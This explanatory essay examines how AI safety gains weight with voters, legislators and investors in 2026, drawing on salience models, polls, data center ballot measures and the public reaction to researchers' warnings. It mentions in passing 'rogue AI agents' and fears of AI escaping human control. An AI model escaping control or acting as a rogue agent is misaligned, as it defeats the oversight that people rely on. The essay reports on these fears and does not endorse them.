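# How AI safety becomes a political and investor concern, and what changes that attention

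## What it means for an issue to be salient

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether because people misuse them or because the systems act against their makers' intentions. At first it mainly concerned a small number of researchers. By 2026 legislators, campaign donors, company lawyers and investors were dealing with it too, though they usually considered several other issues more pressing. Political scientists use the word *salience* for the weight an issue carries when people decide how to vote, what to legislate or what to buy.

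Salience is different from concern, which is what people express when asked. Concern about AI is common. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) cites an AP-NORC poll in which 64% held that view. But people can answer a poll without giving anything up, so their answers don't show what they would sacrifice to get their way.

A hypothetical voter, Ruth, thinks AI is moving too fast, wants the government to test the most capable models before companies release them, and reads about the subject most weeks. In November she votes for the candidate she trusts to bring down grocery prices, even though that candidate opposes AI rules. Her vote is consistent with her views, because she can be concerned about AI, support a policy on it and follow media coverage of it while giving it little weight when she votes.

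### The weight on an issue

"Weight" can be taken literally. Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, sets out the model that voting researchers have in mind: a voter prefers the candidate whose positions lie closest to her own, and the distance on each issue counts in proportion to how much she cares about it. In simplified form,

total distance = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₘdₘ

where each d is the gap between voter and candidate on one issue, each w is the weight on that issue, and the weights add up to 1. The salience of an issue, in the original sense, is its w.

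Suppose Ruth votes on two issues only, with a weight of 0.9 on prices and 0.1 on AI. The first candidate is 1 point from her on AI and 5 points away on prices. The second is 9 points away on AI and 4 on prices. The weighted distances add up to 4.6 for the first candidate and 4.5 for the second, so Ruth picks the second, who is closer to her overall despite being much further away on AI. The example is deliberately close, but real elections are often close too. If her weight on AI rose from 0.10 to 0.12, she would switch. An issue can therefore decide some votes long before it is anyone's main concern, provided the candidates are far apart on it and near each other on the rest. If both candidates took the same position on AI, it couldn't decide her vote however much she cared about it.

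Support for a policy can hold steady while the issue's salience falls sharply. Resources for the Future, an American environmental research institute, reviewed a decade of polling and found that people had largely stopped naming pollution, unprompted, among the "biggest" problems, yet still supported environmental protection. Salience can also fall in the short run. Good Authority, a political science site, explains that a pandemic or a recession can push immigration out of voters' minds even though nothing has eased their worries about it.

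### What people mean by "AI"

Ruth worries about what the most capable models might do. Her neighbor may tell the same pollster that he worries about AI, but be thinking of the data center at the end of his road. AI safety shares a name and news coverage with at least five other worries, and they need quite different remedies.

| Worry | The harm | A typical remedy |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | Serious misuse, or systems acting against their makers' intentions | Testing, security and monitoring of the most capable models |
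| Jobs | Lost work and lower wages | Retraining, income support |
| Children | Chatbots that harm or exploit minors | Age checks, limits on companion apps |
| Electricity and data centers | Higher bills, water and land use | Utility pricing, zoning |
| Bias | Unfair decisions on loans, hiring or policing | Audits, anti-discrimination law |
| Fraud | Cloned voices, fake images, scams | Identity checks, criminal penalties |

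Worries about jobs and electricity are the easiest to separate from worries about safety. A system that replaces a bookkeeper is doing what its maker wanted, and a data center draws the same power whether or not the model inside it is safe. These are also the worries that people can most easily picture. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that seven in ten Americans expect AI to cut jobs. UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026) found that 65% oppose a data center in their own community. Their reasons included resource use, disruption, utility bills and a general distrust of AI and the AI industry. Only the distrust has much to do with how AI systems behave.

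The other three issues overlap with AI safety. Fraud is a form of misuse, and it becomes more of a safety issue as the possible damage grows. A chatbot that encourages a child to self-harm is usually behaving in a way its maker did not intend, and so is a hiring tool that marks down women. A law on either problem may create testing rules that are later used for larger risks, or it may take up the time a legislature had for AI that year.

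The AI harms people hear about depend partly on which news outlets they read. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected 31,252 articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 by outlets in six countries, and used a language model to sort the harms they described. Socioeconomic and environmental harms came up most overall. In the United States, left-leaning outlets also gave the most space to these harms, while right-leaning outlets gave the most to malicious use. The sample leaves out paywalled articles, so it is only a rough guide, but it gives reason to ask which harms people have in mind when "concern about AI" rises.

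### How to measure salience, and what each measure misses

The oldest way to measure salience is to ask an open question: "What is the most important problem facing the country?" Someone who answers "prices" adds nothing to the count for AI. Answers vary widely, so even a dominant issue gets a small share. In WashU's *Americans' Top Concerns Reflect Both Common Ground and Partisan Splits*, only 6.1–7.5% of respondents gave the most common term, "inflation", so 2% for AI would be a stronger result than it sounds.

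Wlezien has a more basic objection to the question. People name an issue when it is both important to them and going badly, so the answer is roughly importance multiplied by trouble, and they report only the issue with the largest product. Somebody who cares intensely about national defense won't mention it in a peaceful year. Using American data from 1973 to 2000, Wlezien showed that mentions of the economy rose when economic indicators weakened. So if grocery prices settled down, Ruth might start answering "AI" without having changed her mind about AI.

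Jennings and Wlezien (2011), in *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?*, found that people give strikingly similar answers whether they are asked for the most important "problem" or the most important "issue". They concluded that a good measure of importance "remains elusive". Respondents also interpret the question differently. Johns (2010), in *Measuring issue salience in British elections*, separates those who name what matters to them personally from those who name whatever seems to be at the top of the national agenda. In the 2005 British campaign, respondents who named the prominent issues were often not especially knowledgeable, which suggests that their answers partly reflected media coverage.

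Ranked lists and importance ratings at least give AI a chance to appear. But the pollster chooses which other issues to include, and on a ratings question Ruth can call prices, health care and AI all "very important" without choosing among them. In *New Measures of Issue Salience*, Niemi and Bartels (1985) found no sign that the importance ratings Americans gave in 1979 and 1980 predicted how heavily each issue counted in their vote. That result raises doubts about any news coverage that ranks issues, including the report in Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* that AI had overtaken guns, climate change and abortion as an election issue.

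Asking "was this a factor in your vote?" focuses on the choice itself, but Ruth can truthfully say yes even though other concerns outweighed AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) found that 71% prefer candidates who back stricter AI guardrails. This finding has a similar weakness, because it shows which way AI influences voters but very little about how strongly. Experiments that show people pairs of invented candidates who differ on several issues at once come closer to measuring AI's weight, because a position on AI then has to compete with a position on prices.

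For legislatures, researchers count words and bills. The share of parliamentary speech that mentions AI is a fair measure of attention, but it counts a minister promising growth the same as a backbencher warning of extinction. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, found that of 1,477 messages about AI that members of Congress posted on Twitter between 2017 and 2019, 417 dealt with innovation, 413 with ethics and 187 with international competition. "Ethics" covered bias, transparency and human rights as well as safety. Bill counts seem like stronger evidence than they are, because one willing member can introduce a bill in the US and most bills die. Twenty states copying the same template can also look like a broad surge of interest, while a single federal clause overriding all twenty would count only once.

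The usual measure of an issue's salience to business is how many companies mention it in their filings. Public companies in the US have to describe the risks that could hurt their shareholders, and counting how many mention AI is simple. But lawyers add these passages partly because a company that has disclosed a risk is harder to sue for hiding it, and they borrow wording from one another. A rising count may mean that boards are worried, but it may also mean that more lawyers have adopted the same wording.

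### Four accounts of how attention moves

Anthony Downs's *Up and down with ecology* (1972) argued that Americans rarely keep their attention on one domestic problem for long. In the first stage of this "issue-attention cycle", a problem alarms experts but few others. Dramatic events then alarm the public, who are also very confident that society can fix the problem quickly. People slowly learn how much a fix would cost and that many of them benefit from the arrangements causing the problem. They lose interest as they grow discouraged, frightened or bored and a newer issue arrives. After that, the problem persists but gets only occasional attention, though most of the agencies and programs set up during the alarm survive.

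If concern about AI followed this cycle, Ruth's worry would peak after a scare and fade once she learned what she might have to give up to slow AI down. Downs expected the cycle for problems with three features: most people do not suffer from them directly, the arrangements behind them benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and they do not stay exciting for long. Catastrophic risk from AI has the first feature, since the catastrophe hasn't happened. It largely has the second, since Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found that nearly half of Americans view AI favorably and that even more use it weekly. It lacks the third, because AI keeps generating news. Downs also thought that conditions were usually at their worst before the public noticed, which fits poorly with a technology that grows more capable every year. Public concern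 about AI therefore seems more likely to surge repeatedly than to rise and fall once.

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) is about why attention to a problem so often leads to no government action. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, summarizes his theory. Problems, proposed solutions and political conditions develop in three separate streams, and occasionally a "policy window" opens in which someone can join them. Kingdon called the people who do this, often after years of preparation, policy entrepreneurs. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) stress that the solution may have to exist beforehand, because attention often shifts before anyone can design one, and that most windows close unused. For AI, this predicts that an incident will produce a law only where a draft already exists and leaders have a motive to pass it. It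 also suggests that the law may address whichever AI worry had a draft ready, so a frightening failure of a frontier model (one of the most capable at the time) could easily lead to a bill about children's chatbots.

Critics say the framework's users share its terms but define them differently. A policy window is also much easier to identify after a law has passed. Schiff tested a narrower point, whether public attention to AI precedes congressional attention, by tracking about 4.9 million public tweets alongside congressional ones. Public attention came first when people discussed AI in general or its economic promise, but not when they discussed ethics. The method shows which came first, not whether one caused the other, and the data end in 2019, before most people had used a capable chatbot.

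Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones asked why the same institutions produce years of little change and then abrupt change. Their explanation, restated in Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006), in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, begins with limited attention. A government can handle thousands of issues at once only by leaving each to its own community of specialists, who make small adjustments. Congress and the president can take up just a few issues at a time. A favorable public image protects the specialists, as the image of progress and expertise once protected civilian nuclear power. When opponents associated nuclear power with danger and environmental damage, newcomers got involved and the old arrangement began to collapse.

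Once an issue attracts wide attention, each reaction feeds the next. In the late 1960s, press coverage of crime, public worry about it and congressional hearings rose together, and Baumgartner and colleagues decline to say which of the three came first. Congress passed a major crime act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. For AI, the theory predicts long periods in which little legislation passes, then a burst out of proportion to whatever triggered it, most likely after the image of AI has shifted from prosperity to danger. It also suggests that state legislatures will act while the federal government is deadlocked. It doesn't predict when any of this will happen, and reaching the agenda doesn't guarantee a law.

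The fourth account concerns political parties. In *Issue Ownership in Presidential Elections* (1996), Petrocik argues that candidates emphasize the issues on which their party has a reputation for competence, and that campaigns work largely by making those issues the standard by which people vote. If neither party owns AI, neither gains much by advertising on it, and Ruth will hear about prices instead. Neither party clearly owned AI in the fall of 2026. Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, reported a small Republican lead on the issue in a New York Times/Siena poll. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* showed the Democrats well ahead, and in October Navigator Research found a small Democratic advantage, with many people unsure or trusting neither party.

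Green and Jennings use decades of polls from five countries to trace how parties gain and lose ownership of an issue through events and their record in office. A party with a clear lead on AI would have every reason to talk about it, and its opponent would have reason to change the subject or focus on a different concern about AI. That would make AI count for more in Ruth's vote, but it would also make AI a partisan issue.

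### When a risk becomes an investor's business

An investor theme is an expected change in the world, such as an aging population or the building of AI data centers, that investors use to pick and group companies across industries. Investors need to be able to identify the companies that would gain or lose from the change and trade their shares. That is easy for AI as a source of growth but harder for AI safety, because it is less obvious whose shares rise when systems are safer.

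The manager of Ruth's pension fund may share her fears about AI and still leave them out of the fund's decisions, because the fund weighs a risk by how much it changes a company's value. In the simplest case, a company that earns a steady amount C every year is worth C divided by r, where r is the yearly return investors demand for holding it, also known as the cost of capital. With earnings of $100 million and a required return of 10%, the company is worth $1 billion. A risk can lower that value by reducing the company's cash, as when a one-time $50 million fine takes off at most 5%. It can also make investors or lenders demand a higher return, and if r rises from 10% to 11%, the value falls by 9%, to about $909 million. Or it can threaten the company's right to operate, through a ban, a lost license or a court order. A 5% chance of an immediate and permanent shutdown takes 5% off the value,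 as much as the fine.

Investors calculating returns don't count harm to other people until a court, a regulator, an insurer or departing customers make it cost the company money. Some funds exclude companies on ethical grounds, but a manager with a duty to earn returns generally waits for one of those financial consequences. That is why a lawsuit over a chatbot can interest investors more than a warning about extinction. A catastrophe big enough to ruin the whole market is even harder to act on, because the fund would also lose money on whatever shares it had bought instead.

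## Why wide concern about AI moves few votes

In 2026, nearly every poll that asked Americans whether the government should do more about AI found that most said yes, regardless of who paid for it. Fox News ran one of the more careful surveys on May 15–18. A Democratic firm and a Republican firm jointly surveyed 1,002 registered voters, drawn at random from a national voter file, and interviewed most of them by phone. Balara (2026), in *Fox News Poll*, reports that 40% thought it "extremely" urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and another 37% "very" urgent. When voters had to choose a priority, 80% chose protecting the public interest and 19% chose promoting innovation.

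An advocacy group, the AI Policy Institute, got a similar number with a quite different question. Its report *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) covers 1,007 likely voters surveyed on June 10–11 through opt-in online panels. Respondents chose between two approaches. One would require companies to adopt safety and security measures for their most advanced models, including guardrails against bioweapons and AI that evades human control. The other would leave users responsible for anything illegal they did with AI. Respondents preferred the first by 78% to 8%, with 14% unsure.

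Regulation polls well when the alternative is no regulation. When the alternative was voluntary government review, required review led by a smaller margin, 65% to 22%. Support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight wordings, so the wording changed support by up to 19 points, though a majority supported oversight in every version. The survey's highest figure, 86% for a guaranteed "off switch" on the most powerful systems, came from asking people whether they agreed with a statement that mentioned no drawback.

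The polling firm Change Research did include a drawback when it surveyed 2,702 registered voters on April 3–7, asking them to weigh stricter AI rules against the chance that China would take the lead. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority still wanted the stricter rules, but doesn't give the exact share. More Republicans favored the stricter rules than opposed them. This is better evidence than a question with no trade-off, but it asked voters to risk the country's position in a technology race rather than anything of their own.

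Closer to the election, Reuters and Ipsos polled registered voters over six days ending on October 5. International Business Times' *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (2026) reports that 84% saw AI as a threat to American workers. A Taiwanese report on the same poll, 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026), adds that fewer saw big companies (73%) or illegal immigration (60%) as a threat to workers. It also reports that 62% worried AI could escape control and endanger humanity's future. 57% thought the Trump administration wasn't taking the risks seriously enough, and 54% thought the same of Congress.

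A month before the midterms, most voters thought AI was dangerous and that Washington wasn't doing enough about it. But AI wasn't most Americans' top issue. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said so in the same report and added that it shouldn't be.

### What voters named in November

In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about 4 in 10 voters called the economy the most important issue facing the country, and about 3 in 10 named the state of democracy. That left roughly 3 in 10 for all other issues combined.

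An earlier poll gave a similar result. Ipsos (2026) asked 1,215 adults on August 21–24 what the most important problem facing the US was. The economy, unemployment and jobs came first with 22%, followed by threats to democratic values with 13% and corruption with 11%. AI isn't among the fourteen problems in the published results, and "other" drew 7%, so at most 7% gave AI as a separate answer. Some people probably had AI in mind when they gave a different answer, since a bookkeeper who expects to lose her job to AI could reasonably say "jobs".

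After the election, the Republican polling firm Cygnal included AI in a list of possible reasons for a person's vote. Its founder, Brent Buchanan, said AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent" (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). Mills gives neither the sample size nor the exact question, so the precise figure deserves some caution, but it is broadly in line with other results. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) cites an October NBC News poll in which 3% called AI data centers the most important issue facing the country.

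Yet the same Reason article reports exit polls in which a majority of voters called AI data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also describes them as a major factor for over half of voters, but not the most crucial issue.

Low turnout among people who worry about AI is unlikely to explain the low numbers, because older Americans worry more and are much more reliable voters. In the Fox News poll, 84% of voters aged 65 and over called AI regulation urgent, against 69% of those under 30. The AI Policy Institute found a wider gap, with 73% of the oldest group more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41% of the youngest.

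### How 1% and "over half" can both be right

| What pollsters asked about | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|
| What drove the vote, from a list | AI | 1% |
| The most important issue facing the country | AI data centers | 3% |
| Whether it was a crucial or major factor in the vote | AI data centers | Over half |
| How urgent it is for the government to act | AI regulation | 77% extremely or very urgent |

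The questions in each row differ in subject and in how many answers a person may give. The subject matters because a data center is a building, while AI includes everything from chatbots to missile guidance. The first two questions allow only one answer, while the other two let people say yes to as many things as they like. So Ruth, who votes mainly on grocery prices, can answer "prices" to the first question, "major factor" to the third and "very urgent" to the fourth.

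So much of the gap comes from the form of the question, and neither form measures how many votes AI changed. The top-issue question leaves out people for whom AI decided a close choice, and the "factor" question includes people who would have voted the same way regardless. Many people seem to have been in the second group. CBS News found that most Republicans opposed a data center in their own area and still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates, even though opponents of data centers as a whole leaned Democratic.

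### An illustration with 1,000 voters

These numbers are invented, but their proportions resemble those in the polls. Suppose 1,000 people are choosing between a candidate who supports stricter AI rules and one who opposes them, and would split 500–500 if AI never came up. Of these people, 800 want the rules and 200 don't, but only 10, or 1%, vote on AI alone.

If the 10 have the same mix of views as everyone else, 8 want the rules and 2 don't. Half of the 8 were going to vote for her anyway, so only 4 switch to her, and 1 of the other 2 switches away from her. She wins by only 6 votes, 503 to 497, even though voters agree with her by four to one.

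That understates her advantage, because AI can also decide the votes of people who otherwise find the candidates about equal. Suppose there are another 40 such voters, and half of them give AI some real weight. Those 20 would have split 10–10, but now they split 16–4 in her favor, and she wins by 509 to 491.

| Situation | Result | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| Both candidates take the same position on AI | 500–500 | 0 |
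| They differ, and 10 people vote on AI alone | 503–497 | 6 |
| They differ, and AI also breaks ties for 20 others | 509–491 | 18 |
| All 1,000 vote directly on the rules | 800–200 | 600 |

A lead of 18 votes in 1,000 is 1.8 percentage points, which would decide a close race but make little difference in most others. The last row shows a ballot measure. Opinion is the same as in the other rows, but the question is only about AI, so voters don't have to weigh it against grocery prices. In the weighted-distance model, this raises AI's weight from a small fraction to 1.

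### Why data centers drew votes

On November 3, opponents of data center development won 40 of 41 local contests on the issue. In those 40, voters approved 27 measures that limited data centers or expressed opposition to them, including five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). They rejected the other 13, which would have helped developers or endorsed their plans. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down a proposed review requirement for certain developments.

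These lopsided results show which side people are on, but very little about how much the issue counts when it competes with other issues. The places that voted also weren't typical of the country. Communities mostly vote on data centers when someone wants to build one or when residents fear that someone will. By Bonatesta's breakdown, 21 of the 41 contests were in Ohio, and nine were non-binding.

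Data centers became a live political issue, unlike AI in general, partly because voters could do something about them. A town can refuse a data center a building permit, but it can't decide how a company in San Francisco tests its models. Data centers also affect the people who live near them, through noise, traffic and possibly higher electric bills. Reason argues that voters' main worry about data centers was electricity prices, and that their anger therefore added to the wider anger about the cost of living. If so, data centers drew more political attention because they were tied to the issue that most people were already voting on.

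Data centers are also unpopular. In the UMass Poll, only 11% of respondents supported having one nearby, and nearly half were strongly opposed. Even Republicans opposed it by 52% to 18%. Participants in Buchanan's focus groups called the buildings "soulless" and complained that "nobody actually works" there. Telling people that data centers keep GPS and Netflix running didn't help much, because both already seemed to work fine.

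AI safety probably gave many voters little reason to choose one party over the other. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated every sitting member of Congress on five subjects, from 1 (AI skeptic) to 5 (AI booster). The party averages were close on safety, jobs and the economy, regulation, and national security, and far apart only on data centers, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97.

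It is harder to establish whether data centers moved many votes between candidates. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats with tough positions on data centers won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, all long held by Republicans. In Ohio's Senate race, CBS News (2026) found that people who opposed a data center in their community voted for the Democrat, Sherrod Brown. In an exit poll commissioned by the advocacy group Climate Power, Democrats led by 21 points on the issue among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). Data centers may have changed votes, but we would also expect these results if Democrats won for other reasons and Democratic voters disliked data centers.

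Newsweek's own evidence has the same problem. It found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time of publication were AI boosters, but that means little without knowing how many of the Republicans who kept their seats were boosters too. (Its Senate figures are shakier still, since it describes two defeated senators out of five as 60%.)

Reason argues that this was a data center election, but it concedes that Democrats who featured data centers in their ads tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. It says this is because nearly everyone had turned against data centers by then, so attacking them no longer set a candidate apart. That's plausible, since Mills reports that Greg Abbott, who lost the Texas governorship, and Josh Shapiro, who kept Pennsylvania's, had both become more skeptical of data centers as the election approached. Another possible explanation is that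 candidates in difficult races were the ones who tried the message. Data centers probably helped Democrats a little in a year when they were winning anyway, but these figures can't measure how much.

### How much of this is about AI safety

Opponents of data centers do mention AI, but usually after other concerns. When people explained their opposition in their own words for the UMass Poll, 28% raised environmental damage, such as the drain on local water, and 15% raised their quality of life, including noise and the look of the site (Talking Points Memo, *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, 2026). Some also cited a general distrust of AI and its makers. *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) found that views had worsened since January, but that many Americans were still unsure about data centers or unfamiliar with them.

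People who worked on the campaigns thought opposition to data centers reflected a broader unease. At the Newsweek panel Mills covered, Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, said voters weren't angry about any one thing AI was doing but felt that the world was moving faster and slipping out of their control. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, thought wider anxiety about AI colored how people saw data centers, though he also warned against dismissing their complaints about water and power as irrational. On this view, data centers give people a tangible part of AI to oppose.

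The AI Policy Institute's June survey allows a rough test of that idea. It offered voters a ban on local data centers and varied the alternative. When the alternative was data centers with no AI-specific rules, 57% chose the ban and 21% chose the data centers. When the alternative included guardrails on the AI inside the data centers, 38% chose the ban and 47% chose the data centers. That 19-point drop, a third of the ban's support, suggests that people weren't objecting only to noise and water use.

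Not all of that third can be credited to AI safety, because the guardrails combined protections against extreme risks with transparency rules and retraining for workers. A person could have come to favor the offer for the retraining alone. The word "guardrails" is also reassuring, and some people may have been glad that someone would be in charge. The 38% who wanted a ban even with the guardrails presumably cared more about the building.

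The measures that passed in November look even less like safety policy. Issue 28 in Grove City, Ohio, for example, requires voter approval for any project that would cover more than 50 acres, draw more than 20 megawatts or use more than half a million gallons of water a day. A company could comply by building the same data center one county over and training the same model there. The bans and moratoriums may slow AI down by making construction harder, and some voters may have wanted that. But none of the measures on Bonatesta's list requires anyone to test, monitor or secure an AI system. The measures are weak evidence that people vote on AI safety, though they are good evidence that people dislike data centers.

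### Which messages move people

If AI safety doesn't move votes by itself, campaigners can try to find a version of it that does. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans on October 20–21, 2025. There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk, meaning human extinction or something close to it. Each person answered 15 questions, each time choosing the most and least compelling of four messages picked at random. This method, called maximum difference scaling, stops people from rating everything highly, which they can do when a pollster asks how urgent something is.

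Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons got a modest response. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24. The messages about children scored consistently, so their success didn't depend on a single message. The average for mental health was much lower because of one unpopular message.

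Trippenbach and colleagues offer three reasons why extinction ranked low: people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate anything that grows exponentially, and struggle to connect with a danger unlike anything they have lived through. The test can't be used to distinguish between these reasons, and it would have produced the same ranking if people had simply thought extinction unlikely.

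It also measured which messages people found compelling, without asking them to sign or do anything. This limit is especially important for jobs, the winning theme. People in the focus groups cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with politics, and they tended to think it was up to them to retrain. A message about jobs can therefore win the comparison without getting people to vote.

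People can choose jobs over the more extreme worry about AI without rejecting that worry. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 84% agreed that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and that Congress should ensure it is addressed. Most people will agree with such a statement when someone reads it to them, but it seems that far fewer will choose it over a message about their children.

Some critics of extinction warnings fear that these warnings crowd out attention to harms that are already happening. The message test can't settle this, because it measures the themes against each other. To find out, researchers would have to show an extinction message to one group and not to another, then compare how much each group cares about jobs, bias or fraud. The October Reuters/Ipsos poll does show that people can hold both kinds of worry, though not whether hearing more about one makes them care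 less about the other. If 84% see a threat to workers and 62% fear a loss of control, at least 46% must hold both views, since the two shares add up to 146%.

Safety did well in a much larger experiment, in which the competing priority was innovation. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the US in December 2025. Respondents chose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, in policing or in war. The proposals varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. These features varied independently, so the experiment could isolate each one's effect on people's choices.

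People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first (about 56% against 44%), roughly four times the effect of either of the other two features. The preference was strongest in Britain, Germany and the US and more modest in India. It was also positive in China but wasn't statistically significant. Left–right ideology made no difference. People with high incomes, degrees and managerial or professional jobs cared less about safety than everyone else.

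The experiment is strong evidence that people want safety even when it means giving up some innovation. But every feature in the experiment concerned AI. Nobody had to choose between a safe AI policy and cheaper groceries, so the results don't show how much safety would matter in an election. "Safety" also included public safety in general, and many respondents may not have thought about AI acting against its makers' intentions.

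Trippenbach and colleagues propose a way around the low weight voters give AI. They want campaigners to mobilize people over jobs and children, on the theory that this will make AI as a whole more salient and create demand for rules on its larger risks. Mobilizing people over these issues looks sound, but the data center votes are a reason to doubt that it will create demand for broader rules. The people who organized against a nearby harm got measures written for that harm, in acres, megawatts and gallons. A campaign about children's chatbots could easily end in a bill that requires age checks, and the bill would require testing of frontier models only if somebody wrote that in too.

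## How incidents and expert warnings raise attention

A lot of political attention comes from events that nobody in politics planned. In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. Congress had been arguing over oil spill liability for more than a decade before the spill, and the Oil Pollution Act became law seventeen months after it. The act's requirement that tankers have double hulls stayed in force long after the news coverage ended.

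The spill went through every step that such an event can. Something happens, people blame somebody for it, officials respond, coverage fades, and sometimes a rule or an institution remains. Most events don't go through all of these steps.

The political scientist Thomas Birkland studied oil spills, earthquakes, hurricanes and nuclear accidents. In *After Disaster* (1997), he described what makes an event a potential focusing event, one that could draw public and official attention to a problem all at once. Such an event is sudden and fairly rare. It does harm or suggests that greater harm could follow, and the harm is concentrated in a particular place or group of people. The public and policymakers learn of it at about the same time, so nobody can prepare a reassuring explanation first. Birkland called these events "potential" because organized groups still have to make use of them.

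A warning fits this definition only weakly. It can be sudden, but it doesn't injure anyone, and experts have been warning about AI for years.

### The warnings of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 30,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. Two months later the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

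Public fear that AI would cause human extinction didn't grow after the pause letter. Soon after the letter, YouGov found that 46% of American adult citizens were concerned about this (18% very and 28% somewhat), though AI ranked only fifth among nine possible causes of extinction. When YouGov (2023) asked again in November, the total was 43%. By late 2024 it was 36%, as MarketingProfs reports. The first drop could be chance, but the second is too large to be.

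Roussel and colleagues, two of whom are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, cite the 43% figure as one sign that people increasingly fear losing control of AI. But a single poll can't show an increase, and the figure fell over the series of polls it comes from.

### Why one resignation spread

Researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026. He was 27 and had spent three years working on pretraining, the first major stage of building a model, at OpenAI and then Anthropic, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026). In posts on X, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

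Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (the study of how to make AI systems do what their makers intend) at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him while still working there. Hubinger put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10% and said the company didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. He also said the risk from current models was low, which most headlines left out.

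Other people had given much the same warning as Coxon but drew far less attention. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares how many views the warnings received. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, complaining that safety had become secondary to products, his post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a warning that "the world is in peril" and got about 1 million views in two days. Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days.

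Seniority doesn't explain the difference. In July, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies had signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. They included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, all far more senior than Coxon, but their letter drew no comparable reaction.

Lichtenberg's main explanation is that the public had become more willing to listen. Polls showed opinion turning against data centers in February and March 2026, about when Sharma left, and by September opposition to a local data center had reached at least 71%. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, instead cites the summer's rogue AI agents and AI's breakthroughs in mathematics. He compares earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground. OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem,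 a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, the day Coxon resigned.

Both explanations are plausible, but they are also easy to come up with afterwards. Lichtenberg also offers a less flattering explanation, an "availability cascade", which is Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for what happens when a claim seems more and more plausible because people keep running into it. A few large accounts sharing a post early, or a quirk of timing, could start one. Cascades can spread true warnings as easily as false ones, so Coxon's 100 million views are not evidence that the warning was right, or more right than Sharma's, which got 1 million.

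### What hearing a warning changes

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, directly measured whether people changed their minds, which view counts don't show, though their audience was much smaller and friendlier. On March 11, 2026, about 180 people attended a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares co-wrote. Soares made his case for 13 minutes, Kestin questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35, and then the audience asked questions. The analysis covers the 89 people whose answers from before and after the event they could match.

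Attendees estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power if nobody did much to restrain AI companies. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but that exaggerates the change, because people picked from seven broad ranges and the median moved up by one range. Most people (54 of the 89) gave the same answer both times, while 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it.

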